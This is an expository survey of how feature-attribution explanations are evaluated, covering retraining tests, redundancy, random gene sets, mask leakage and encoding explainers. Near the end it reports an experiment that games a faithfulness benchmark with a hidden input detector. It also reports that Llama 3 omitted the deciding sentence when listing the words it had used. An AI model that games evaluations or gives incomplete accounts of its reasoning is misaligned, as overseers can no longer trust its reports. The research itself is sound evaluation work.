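Keep-and-retrain does provide evidence about data information. Suppose that the tester keeps the same set of features $S$ in every example and trains a new model $\hat g$ on them. The best possible predictor must do at least as well as this one:

$$\max_g P\big(g(X_S) = Y\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\hat g(X_S) = Y\big)$$

Apart from sampling error in the test data, high accuracy after retraining proves that the kept features contain enough information to reach that accuracy. Low accuracy doesn't prove that they lack this information, because the new model may have failed to learn to use it.

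A simulation in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) illustrates both points. Many of its features correlate with one another and with the label. Each round of the experiment removed the most informative remaining feature and trained again. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.7899 in each of the first three rounds, so the remaining features could replace the first ones removed. The score fell to 0.6681 by the seventh round and kept falling until the fourteenth. It then rose, and with one feature left it was about the same as in the tenth round. Removing features cannot add information about the label, so the rise must have come from how the models were trained or from chance.

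### Random genes that predict almost as well

Even as a test of information, equal accuracy does little to distinguish the chosen features if almost any others would have done as well. On ImageNet, a random tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the original accuracy. In *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) looked for the same effect in 30 datasets, most of which record the activity of thousands of genes in tissue samples. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on random subsets of 1 to 2,000 features, drawing 20 subsets of each size. They report that small random subsets matched or beat the full set on 28 datasets, and conclude that "any arbitrary set of features is as good as any other".

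Their detailed results are weaker than this. Random subsets matched or exceeded the full set on 15 datasets and came within 2 or 5% of it on another 13. The comparison also uses AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A subset can match the full set's AUC without matching its accuracy. When Neekhra and colleagues trained on one collection of lung samples and tested on another, 200 of the 54,675 gene measurements gave about the same AUC as all of them, but no random subset reached the full set's accuracy. Random subsets clearly failed on two datasets, a text dataset and Madelon. Madelon is an artificial dataset with a few relevant features among many noise features, so a small random subset will usually miss most of the relevant ones.

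Neekhra and colleagues also compared random genes with gene lists selected in earlier studies. The table gives percentage accuracies for the five comparisons in which the selected list and the single random subset were the same size.

| Dataset and size of list | All genes | Published list | One random subset | Ensemble, random subsets of the same size | Ensemble, about 1% of genes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
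| Many cancers, 50 genes | 94.6 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Leukaemia, 35 genes | 94.3 | 86 | 79 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Leukaemia, 51 genes | 94.3 | 98.6 | 86 | 93 | 91.4 |
| Leukaemia, another list of 51 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 86 | 96 (200 genes) | 91.4 |
| Lung cells, 5 genes | 68.9 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 64.7 | 73.3 |

The published list beats the single random subset every time, by 7 to 13 points, so the choice of genes clearly matters at these sizes. The leukaemia data come from only 72 patients, so each patient accounts for 1.4 points, but the gaps are much larger than that.

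The ensembles close two-thirds of the gap in the first row and just over half in the third. With 35 genes, the ensemble beats the published list. But each ensemble combines nine models trained on different random subsets, so at 50 genes per model it can use up to 450 genes. The comparison is therefore not between equal numbers of genes, but it does show that the information in a good short list is also available from a larger number of ordinary genes.

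A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let every gene carry the same faint trace of it:

$$x_j = 0.2\,y + \epsilon_j$$

The noise terms $\epsilon_j$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best prediction from $k$ genes is the sign of their sum, which is right with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One gene gives 58%, 50 genes give 92%, and 200 genes give 99.8%. Any 200 genes would pass a keep-and-retrain test almost perfectly, although no gene is more informative than any other. Real genes differ in how informative they are, so a good selection has an advantage when the list is short. Neekhra and colleagues suspect that the signal in their data is also spread thinly over many features.

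### Random signatures in breast cancer

Cancer researchers met this problem years before ROAR. They would find a set of genes whose activity reflects a biological process, such as wound healing, show that this "signature" predicts how long patients survive, and take this as evidence that the process matters in the disease. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested 47 published signatures on data from 295 patients and compared each with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size.

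Of the 47 signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than the random gene sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors. Signatures of laughter after a meal and of social defeat in mice were too.

The main reason was that tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous, and cell division affects the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA. In the breast cancer data, 58% of the measured genes correlated with the index. After they adjusted the data for the index, most signatures lost most of their power to predict survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough to remove the cell-division signal, because so many other genes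 also carried it.

Venet and colleagues split the patients into two groups by the main pattern of variation in each gene set and compared the groups' survival, so this was not a retraining test. But the same faulty inference is involved, that the chosen features must be special because they predict the outcome well. Venet and colleagues stress that their results don't count against using the signatures in the clinic, where accurate prediction is valuable whatever its source.

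*Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer* uses a procedure closer to remove-and-retrain. It discards a signature's genes and all other genes that share their biological meaning, then builds replacement sets from the rest. A great many of these sets predicted outcomes as well as the originals did. A tumour sample seems to contain thousands of partial copies of the label, compared with the single spare copy in the coin-flip example.

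Not all cancers behave this way. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, repeated the analysis on 34 datasets with random sets of 64 genes. By chance, about 5% of the sets should be significantly associated with survival. The actual share was significantly higher in 17 datasets and significantly lower in seven. It was 99% in a dataset that combined two kinds of brain tumour, 21% in breast cancer and 4% in ovarian cancer. Adjusting for cell division removed the excess in only two of the 17, and Shimoni suggests that hidden subtypes of a disease may explain some of the rest. A tester therefore has to measure redundancy in the data at hand rather than assume a standard level.

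### Comparing with random subsets of equal size

A random baseline tests whether the ranking picked better features than chance would. If 200 random genes do as well as the 200 top-ranked ones, the high accuracy of the top-ranked genes isn't evidence for the ranking. The baseline has to keep the same number of features and average many draws, because single draws can vary widely. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods that select features without using the labels with the average of 100 random draws. When at most a tenth of the features were kept, the average scores of the best and worst draws differed by up to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 23 datasets and five types of classifier, none of the eight methods did significantly better than the random average. These methods don't explain a model, so the result doesn't show how well attribution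 methods work, but comparing the eight methods only with one another would not have revealed it.

Several of the methods did much worse than random selection on image datasets. Rajabinasab and colleagues think this is because the methods picked neighbouring pixels, which largely repeat one another, while random selection covers the whole picture. Comparing equal numbers of pixels doesn't correct for their arrangement, so a faithful attribution map that concentrates on one small region would have the same handicap under keep-and-retrain. Under remove-and-retrain it would have an advantage, because random removal leaves some neighbours of each missing pixel in place.

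The baseline fixes the problem of a test that is too easy to pass, but not the problem of the unused copy. In the coin-flip example, keeping $x_2$ gives 100% accuracy, well above the 83% for a random feature, even though $f$ ignores $x_2$.

### Removing features at several levels

Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until the last of several redundant features is gone. This is one reason why they tested several levels of removal. They expected a sharp drop at the point where a redundant set runs out. The coin flip shows what the extra levels add:

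| Ranking | Accuracy after removing the first feature | After removing the first two |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 100% | 50% |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 100% | 50% |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 100% | 100% |

The drop in the second column shows that $x_1$ and $x_2$ carried the same information, which a test at one level would have missed. But the first two rankings get identical scores, although only the first starts with the feature that $f$ uses. The third ranking gets a worse score, even though it describes $f$ as well as the first does, because it also starts with that feature and $f$ ignores both $x_2$ and $x_3$. Testing at more levels shows how much information the features share, but not which of the features sharing it $f$ uses.

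### Ranking again after each removal

A faithful ranking of $f$ need not put $x_2$ above the noise, yet it gets a worse score under plain ROAR if it doesn't. Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to remove this penalty. After each round of removal, they train a new model on what is left and apply the attribution method to that model to decide what to remove next. In a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method might put "great" first and give "liked" a low score, because the model needed only one of them. Once "great" is gone, a new model has to use "liked", and a faithful method should now give it a high score.

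The procedure works on the coin flip. After $x_1$ is removed, the new model depends on $x_2$, the method ranks $x_2$ first, and removing it lowers accuracy to 50%. The procedure also worked on the artificial data with four informative features out of 16. When Madsen and colleagues ranked the features by a linear model's weights, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct order, while plain ROAR gave a worse one. They also tested hospital records, which are repetitive and average more than 2,200 words. On these records, plain gradients did better than random at finding the words that indicate diabetes only when the ranking was recomputed.

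The procedure can find more redundancy when it removes less at a time. Madsen and colleagues normally masked 10% of the words per round, about 51 words for the RoBERTa language model on the diabetes records. One such round, guided by Integrated Gradients, lowered performance to 65%. Masking just ten words, but training a new model and computing a new ranking after each, lowered it to 55%. Re-ranking after every word found repeated information that the larger step had left in the text, but doing this for a whole document would take far too much computing.

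Madsen and colleagues treat a method's failure to beat a random ranking as inconclusive under plain ROAR, but as a sign that the method is unfaithful under Recursive ROAR. The second conclusion is too strong, because their own results with different step sizes show that some redundancy can remain after a round that removes 10% of the features.

A method can also score well while being wrong about the original model. Suppose that a method wrongly names $x_2$ as the important feature in $f$. After the tester removes $x_2$, the retrained model has to use $x_1$. The method then names $x_1$, and removing it lowers accuracy to 50%, which is a perfect result despite the mistake about $f$. A method that ignores the model and ranks features by how well each predicts the label would do equally well.

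With each round, the original model has less influence over which words are masked. If words are masked in steps of 10%, then by the time half are masked, four-fifths of the masked words were chosen by explaining later models. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates how faithful a method is for a model architecture, not for one trained model. The test can help a developer choose a method for a whole project, but it can't confirm what a particular model did.

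KAFT-C, the test in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that adjusts only the last layer, can also limit the problem. For the coin flip, this depends on where the original network discards $x_2$. If the frozen layers pass on only $x_1$, the new last layer can't learn anything from $x_2$, so keeping $x_2$ alone gives 50% accuracy, as it should. If the frozen layers pass on both copies and only the old last layer didn't use $x_2$, the new one can start using it, and accuracy is 100% again.

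### When high-ranked and low-ranked features cost the same

Without such checks, an uninformative ROAR result is hard to interpret. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) applied ROAR to two networks that predict a number instead of a class. One predicted house prices in Bangalore, and the other invariant mass from measurements of electron collisions at CERN. They ranked the features with Integrated Gradients and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, then replaced the top-ranked features with average or most common values and retrained.

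For both methods and both datasets, the prediction error rose almost linearly from its value with all the features to its value with none. Removing the features at the top of the ranking therefore raised the error about as much as removing those at the bottom. Hama and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that either the methods can't identify the important features or new networks can replace most features with combinations of the others.

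Their tests without retraining count against the first explanation. They changed one feature at a time from its real value to that of a reference case and measured how far the network's output departed from a straight line between the two predictions. In the insertion version, where higher scores are better, Kernel SHAP scored 0.628 on house prices, Integrated Gradients 0.572 and random orderings −0.020. On the collision data, the scores were 18.5, 18.3 and −0.4, in the same order. Both methods could evidently find features that changed the networks' predictions. But a feature can change individual predictions without mattering much for overall accuracy, so the two kinds of test could disagree even without redundancy.

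The collision data also give a concrete reason to favour the second explanation. Only eight of the 16 features are independent, and the rest follow from them by formulas. For example, the momentum across the beam, $p_t$, satisfies

$$p_t^2 = p_x^2 + p_y^2,$$

so a new network that loses $p_t$ can reconstruct it from the other two. But complete redundancy would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise in error, as in the coin-flip example. A straight line suggests that the remaining features could replace only part of what each removal took away. Measuring the same error on the original networks, without retraining, would be a more direct check. If the error rose much faster there when the top-ranked features went first than when they went last, the networks probably did rely on those features, and retraining had hidden it.

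## Can the pattern of removed features give the answer away?

The pattern of removed features can give the answer away if it differs from one example to the next. The pixels that an attribution method ranks highest can depend on the class that the model predicts. After the removal, a retrained network receives both the remaining pixels and the mask, which is the pattern of gaps. Mask leakage occurs when the masks differ between classes, so that the network can learn to recognise a class by its mask, whatever the remaining pixels contain.

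Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits, and the first ten pixels of the top row, numbered 0 to 9, are black in every image. An explainer runs the model, keeps only pixel $k$ when the model predicts the digit $k$, and paints the rest grey. Every image the model classifies as a seven becomes a grey square with a black dot in position 7. A new network trained on these images only has to learn ten positions to reproduce the old model's predictions, so it matches the old accuracy. The explanation therefore scores very well for keeping the top features, although the kept pixel is black in every original image and the old model may ignore it.

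*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a very similar result for L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from those pixels. The second network classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly from a single pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

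Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much the mask contributes to a retraining score. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after the gaps have their fill value. The accuracy of a retrained network depends on $I(x';C)$, the mutual information between the filled image and the class, which splits as follows:

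$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term on the right, feature information, is what the filled image adds about the class for someone who knows the mask. The second, mask information, is what the mask reveals about the class by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator because it cancels mask information that the network cannot get from the image.

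The information that the image $x'$ and the mask $M$ together carry about $C$ is the same whichever is counted first. Counting the image first gives $I(x';C) + I(C;M\mid x')$, and counting the mask first gives $I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M)$. Equating the two sums gives the identity.

If the ten digits in the digit example are equally common and the old model is always right, identifying the class takes $\log_2 10$ bits, or about 3.32.

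| Fill value | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Information in the filled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Black | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

With a grey fill, the black dot shows which pixel the explainer kept, so the network gets all the mask information. With a black fill, every image becomes a black square, so the network can only guess. The explanation is the same in both rows, but its score falls from perfect to chance.

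The kept pixels can still be meaningful when mask information is high. Suppose a good explainer keeps exactly the strokes of each digit. The outline of the kept region then identifies the digit, and so do the pixels inside it. Because the mask already determines the class, feature information is zero, and the decomposition gives the same numbers as the first row. These numbers show that a network could have succeeded without the pixel values, but not that those values were useless.

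### Why the two retraining tests err in opposite directions

A leak can only help a retrained network, since the network can ignore the mask. When the tester removes the top features, a good ranking should lower accuracy, so leakage makes the ranking look worse than it is. Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible ranking puts the object's pixels first, so the tester removes them, but the gap is on the same side and a new network can still get every answer right.

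When the tester keeps the top features, high accuracy counts as success, so leakage inflates the score. In one example, a map masks pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map explains nothing, yet a retrained network can identify the class from the shape of the mask and reach the best possible accuracy.

The random ranking has no such leak, because its choice of pixels doesn't depend on the image. The leak therefore puts a method at a disadvantage against random when pixels are removed and at an advantage when they are kept. A mask that follows or avoids edges can reveal the outline of a bird, which may help explain why, in the Birdsnap results of Hooker and colleagues, both the top and the bottom tenth of the pixels beat random ones for Integrated Gradients and even for the edge filter.

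### How much real attribution maps leak

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, using Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and three averaged versions of each. They trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white images with none of the original pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They trained a second network to identify which pixels of a filled image were original. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed average colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

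The same SmoothGrad version came last of the four methods based on Integrated Gradients in the test that removed the top pixels before retraining, and first in the test that kept them. This is the expected result for a method whose masks give away the class. Across all eight methods, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of −0.01, so a method's rank in one test did not help predict its rank in the other.

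Their remedy is to fill in the missing pixels so that the mask is hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the side neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

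With this fill, the correlation between the removal and keeping tests rose to 0.61, and the SmoothGrad version came first among the four in both. Retraining also made much less difference. The rankings of the methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 under removal and 0.94 under keeping. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

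Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right, and on the larger Food-101 images the removal and keeping tests agreed slightly less when the new fill was used without retraining. The fill also hides the mask only partly. A generative network hid it better, but took much longer to train and sometimes invented details, such as new markings on a dog. Another drawback is that averaging neighbours partly restores scattered pixels but not a large missing region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring an attribution map often improves its ROAR and ROAD scores.

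ROAD is a deletion test that fills in the removed features less conspicuously. Because it skips retraining, it measures the original trained model's response to the removal, which retraining tests do not.

### Explainers that learn a code

Mask leakage is accidental when the ranking comes from a fixed formula such as a gradient. Methods such as L2X and INVASE can learn to leak, because they train the network that selects features (the selector) together with the one that classifies from them (the predictor). Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions and a small selection. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the features determine the label exactly and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy for a pair penalised for each selected feature is to select at most one. The selector then classifies the input itself and encodes the label in which feature, if any,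 it selects.

Retraining doesn't expose this, because a new network can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because these masks are random, they carry no information about the class, and the classifier has no code to learn. The trained classifier then classifies the images that the explainer has masked. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way, and a control, BASE-X, which uses a similar training procedure but lets its two networks adapt to each other. The table gives the results on handwritten digits.

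| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to about the level of guessing. The result for BASE-X suggests that joint training is responsible, rather than some other detail of the method. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

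A low EVAL-X score can also result from unfamiliar inputs. The random masks used in training keep 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the classifier has never trained on anything like an image with one visible pixel. This could partly explain L2X's poor result. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one background pixel cannot identify a digit, but it would be less certain if the selection were a few informative pixels.

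### Features that decide which others matter

A selection can also be misleading when every selected feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, whose doctors measure troponin, a sign of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can show the scan to the predictor in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the type of image, so the selector can leave troponin out of the explanation.

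Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a definition that covers this case as well as the single-pixel code. An explanation encodes if, for some selections $S$ that occur with positive probability, knowing that the explainer chose $S$ changes the prediction even after one has seen the selected values:

$$p\big(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the explainer chose } S\big) \neq p\big(y \mid x_S\big)$$

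This also handles the outlined digit correctly. If the strokes already determine the digit, knowing that the explainer chose them adds no information, so the explanation doesn't encode.

They test the definition on a problem with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time, and when $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. An explanation that selects $a$ when $c$ is 1, and $b$ otherwise, always includes a feature that matters but omits $c$, which determines whether the label depends on $a$ or $b$. The value of $a$ alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. Knowing that the explanation selected $a$ reveals that $c$ is 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%.

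The table compares this explanation with two that don't encode. The EVAL-X column shows the average log-probability that a perfectly trained EVAL-X classifier would assign to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Features selected | Accuracy, keep and retrain | Accuracy, remove and retrain | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ (encodes) | 90% | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
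| Always $a$ | 70% | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $c$, and $a$ or $b$ depending on it | 90% | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Both retraining tests give the encoding explanation the same perfect result as the complete explanation in the last row. Removal reduces accuracy to chance because $c$ is useless without the flip it points to. A large drop in accuracy under ROAR therefore doesn't show that the explanation includes every important feature.

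EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete explanation, which Puli and colleagues call weak detection. But it fails at strong detection, because it scores the encoding explanation higher than the non-encoding one that always selects $a$. Even weak detection depends on using probabilities, because with accuracy as the measure, EVAL-X would give 90% to both the first and last rows. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports deliberately encoded explanations of film reviews that EVAL-X did not flag.

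Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight $\alpha$ times the information that the choice of features gives about the label beyond what the selected values give. Here that information is about 0.10 in natural units, so with the $\alpha = 20$ used in their experiments, the encoding explanation falls to last place. They prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough $\alpha$ ranks the encoding one lower. But the weight needed depends on the explanation, so a fixed $\alpha$ can miss one that encodes only slightly.

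STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X, a method designed to prevent it. In a task with pictures of cats and dogs, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could select only one of four patches, it always selected the relevant animal instead of the coloured patch. A tight limit on the number of features can therefore produce encoding even when the predictor was trained on random masks.

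In another experiment, Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives describing the film and the reviewer's day. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

### How often explainers miss the deciding feature

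*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a broader class of deciding features, which it calls switch features. A switch affects the outcome only through the range in which its value falls. In the paper's example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate on days below 20°C and of iced drinks on warmer days. If the explainer replaces unselected values with zero, the explainer and predictor can learn to use a zero for temperature as a signal for a warm day. The predictor then does just as well with one fewer feature in the explanation, so the training objective favours leaving temperature out.

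They prove that such a pair can, without losing accuracy, omit a switch at least as often as its value falls in its most common range. In their artificial data, the switch was equally likely to be positive or negative, so a pair could omit it at least 50% of the time. INVASE identified it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, had medians of 100%. The switch also accounted for nearly all of INVASE's omissions. REAL-X did well here because, unlike in the task with one patch, it could select as many features as it needed.

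Hide&Seek replaces unselected values with random draws from each feature's own distribution, so no special value marks a gap. When features are correlated, these draws can form unnatural combinations that a network might learn to recognise. Hide&Seek still found the switch more than 99% of the time with correlations up to 0.9. Ellinson and colleagues argue that drawing the missing values conditionally on the selected ones would make leakage impossible. They treat the set of selected features as fixed, but an explainer chooses it by looking at the data. Suppose an explainer replaces a coin flip with a fresh one only when the original is 1. An original 0 then stays 0, so any 1 in the filled data must have come from an original 1. Random draws make it much harder to read the answer from the pattern of removed features, but they can't guarantee that the pattern carries no information.

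### When the explainer knows the label

Most attribution methods explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed that choosing the true class can give away the answer. Suppose a hospital note suggests a 55% chance of readmission. If the patient was readmitted, an explanation of that class can drop the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" and keep the rest, which might make the chance look like 80%. If the patient was not readmitted, an explanation of the opposite class would keep "denies". The selected words then predict the outcome better than the whole note does.

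EVAL-X doesn't prevent this, because its classifier handles the selected words correctly and the fault lies in how the explainer chose them. Many popular methods, when given the true class, selected subsets that predicted it better than all the features did on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. Classifier errors explained some of this excess but seemed too small to explain most of it.

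Explaining the predicted class removes the advantage on average, since the explainer then has no information beyond what the features contain. The explainer can still make an uncertain prediction look confident by leaving out the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend methods that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. On average, these methods scored better on the recordings and photographs but worse on the notes.

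### A condition that rules out leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, separate two things that a selection can reveal. In their terms, label leakage occurs when the choice of features says more about the label than the selected values do. Feature leakage occurs when the choice reveals the values of features that the explainer left out. In their example, the label is the sum of two fair coin flips:

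| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the explainer shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If we know only that $x_1 = 1$, the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this explainer shows $x_1 = 1$ only when $x_2$ is also 1, so its selection reveals both the hidden flip and the label. A new model could get every label right, even though the explainer shows fewer than one of the two features on average.

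Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. Their method meets this condition by uncovering features in steps. It chooses each new feature using only the values already uncovered, and it can't hide a feature again.

Ordinary attribution rankings don't normally meet the condition. A pixel's place in the top tenth depends on the scores of all the other pixels, which the method usually computes from the whole image. So for retraining tests, the practical question is how much the mask reveals about the label.

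### Which retraining results survive

Leakage casts most doubt on poor scores under removal and good scores under keeping, when the masks differ between examples and the fill is easy to recognise. Integrated Gradients scored poorly under removal in 2019 and well in the keep-and-retrain tests by Cai and colleagues, so both results are open to this doubt. Its 84% on CIFAR-10 in those keep-and-retrain tests is not far above the almost 80% that Rong and colleagues reached with masks alone. The comparison is rough because the networks and masks differed, but the high scores are weak evidence about the kept pixels until somebody measures how much those masks give away about the answer.

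This objection doesn't undermine the large drops for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad under removal. The retrained networks could use the masks and still did poorly, so neither the masks nor the remaining pixels can have helped them much. Leakage also doesn't affect tests that remove the same features from every example, such as the column rankings in *AGOP-IxG* or the experiments with random sets of genes.

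Removing the same features from every image is the only one of these precautions that is fully sufficient, and it works only for rankings of a whole dataset. A tester who needs a separate ranking for each image should never use the true labels of the test images to compute it. The tester can then measure the risk directly by training a network on the masks alone. If that network does no better than guessing, leakage is unlikely to have affected the result much. If it does well, the masks may be leaking or may simply trace the object. A classifier trained on random masks can help tell which, provided that the score uses probabilities and the selections are not too small.

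Even with these precautions, a retraining test does not test the original model. In the example of the coin flip recorded twice, suppose an explainer always selects the copy that the original model doesn't use. Its choice reveals nothing about the answer, but it still gets a perfect score when the tester keeps that copy and retrains.

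## Does a better score mean a better explanation?

A better score doesn't by itself mean a better explanation. Researchers have improved scores through changes that could not have added any information about the model, and some metrics give better scores to deliberately damaged explanations. Researchers can test a metric this way without knowing the correct explanation. They change an explanation in a way that can only make it worse, or repeat a measurement under slightly different conditions, and see how the score changes.

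### Blurred maps score better

If somebody transforms a message without using any other information, the result can't contain more information about the message's source than the message did. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For example, a blurred photograph of a fingerprint can't reveal more about whose finger it was than the sharp original.

In the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo apply the theorem to attribution maps. They write $Z$ for the trained model together with the attribution method, $X$ for the image and $A$ for the resulting map. A fixed rule with no access to the image, the label or the model then turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde A$. For a given image,

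$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;A\mid X),$$

so the new map contains at most as much information about the model as the old one. If it still gets a better ROAR score, extra information about the model can't be the reason.

An example with two features proves that this can happen. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label equal $x_1$. Suppose that half of all models rely on $x_1$ and get a map with the scores (2, 1), while the other half rely on $x_2$ and get (1, 2). The map then contains one bit of information about the model. The processing rule replaces the first score with the sum of both, and the second with a number slightly below that sum. Every model now gets the same map, which contains no information about any of them. ROAR removes the top-ranked feature and retrains:

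| Map | Feature removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original, for a model that uses $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 50% |
| Original, for a model that uses $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 100% |
| Processed, for either model | $x_1$ | 50% |

Lower accuracy is better here, so the empty map beats the original's average of 75%, because the rule happens to put the informative feature first. A rule that always put $x_2$ first would use just as little information about the model but get the worst possible score. The proof therefore shows only that such an improvement is possible, and experiments are needed to show whether simple processing helps on photographs.

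Using photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues first compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without using the model. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, retrained networks reached an accuracy of 0.6195, compared with 0.0533 when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. At 50%, the accuracies were 0.7099 and 0.2815. Removing scattered pixels leaves some of every part of the bird visible, while a large rectangle hides most of it.

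This weakens the evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the 2019 ROAR tests. Both removed whole objects, but Hooker and colleagues compared them only with scattered random pixels and an edge filter. A fair comparison would include random blocks in the same experiment.

Song and colleagues then either blurred ordinary attribution maps with a Gaussian filter or applied max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal gave 81 comparisons for each filter. Under ROAR, max-pooling lowered accuracy in 74 of them and blurring in 76. Under ROAD, which makes the gaps harder to recognise, the counts were 76 and 78. These counts don't show the size of the changes, some of which were small. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are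 already coarse.

Blurring may sometimes improve a ranking. Averaging ten readings from a noisy thermometer also discards information, yet it gives a better estimate of the temperature than a single reading. If an attribution map is a noisy estimate of each pixel's importance, blurring it could bring the ranking closer to the true order without adding information. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, so a better score after blurring doesn't prove that the test has failed. But this can't explain the random rectangle's score, because that ranking never contained information about the model. A higher score alone is therefore not evidence that a ranking contains more information about the model. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the maps' smoothness beside their ROAR scores.

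### Raising scores without changing the explanation

Tests that don't retrain the model have a different weakness. Comprehensiveness, the fall in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are missing, depends on texts that look unlike normal writing. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues exploited this by adding a detector to a classifier of film reviews. The detector distinguishes whole reviews, highlighted words on their own, and reviews without their highlighted words. For whole reviews, the combined system returns the original classifier's output. It gives the original answer a confidence of zero when the highlighted words are missing and 100% when only those words are present.

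With attention weights as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Highlighting a random tenth of the words scored 0.01 with the original classifier and 0.65 with the detector. LIME, the best of the established methods, scored only 0.38 with the original classifier.

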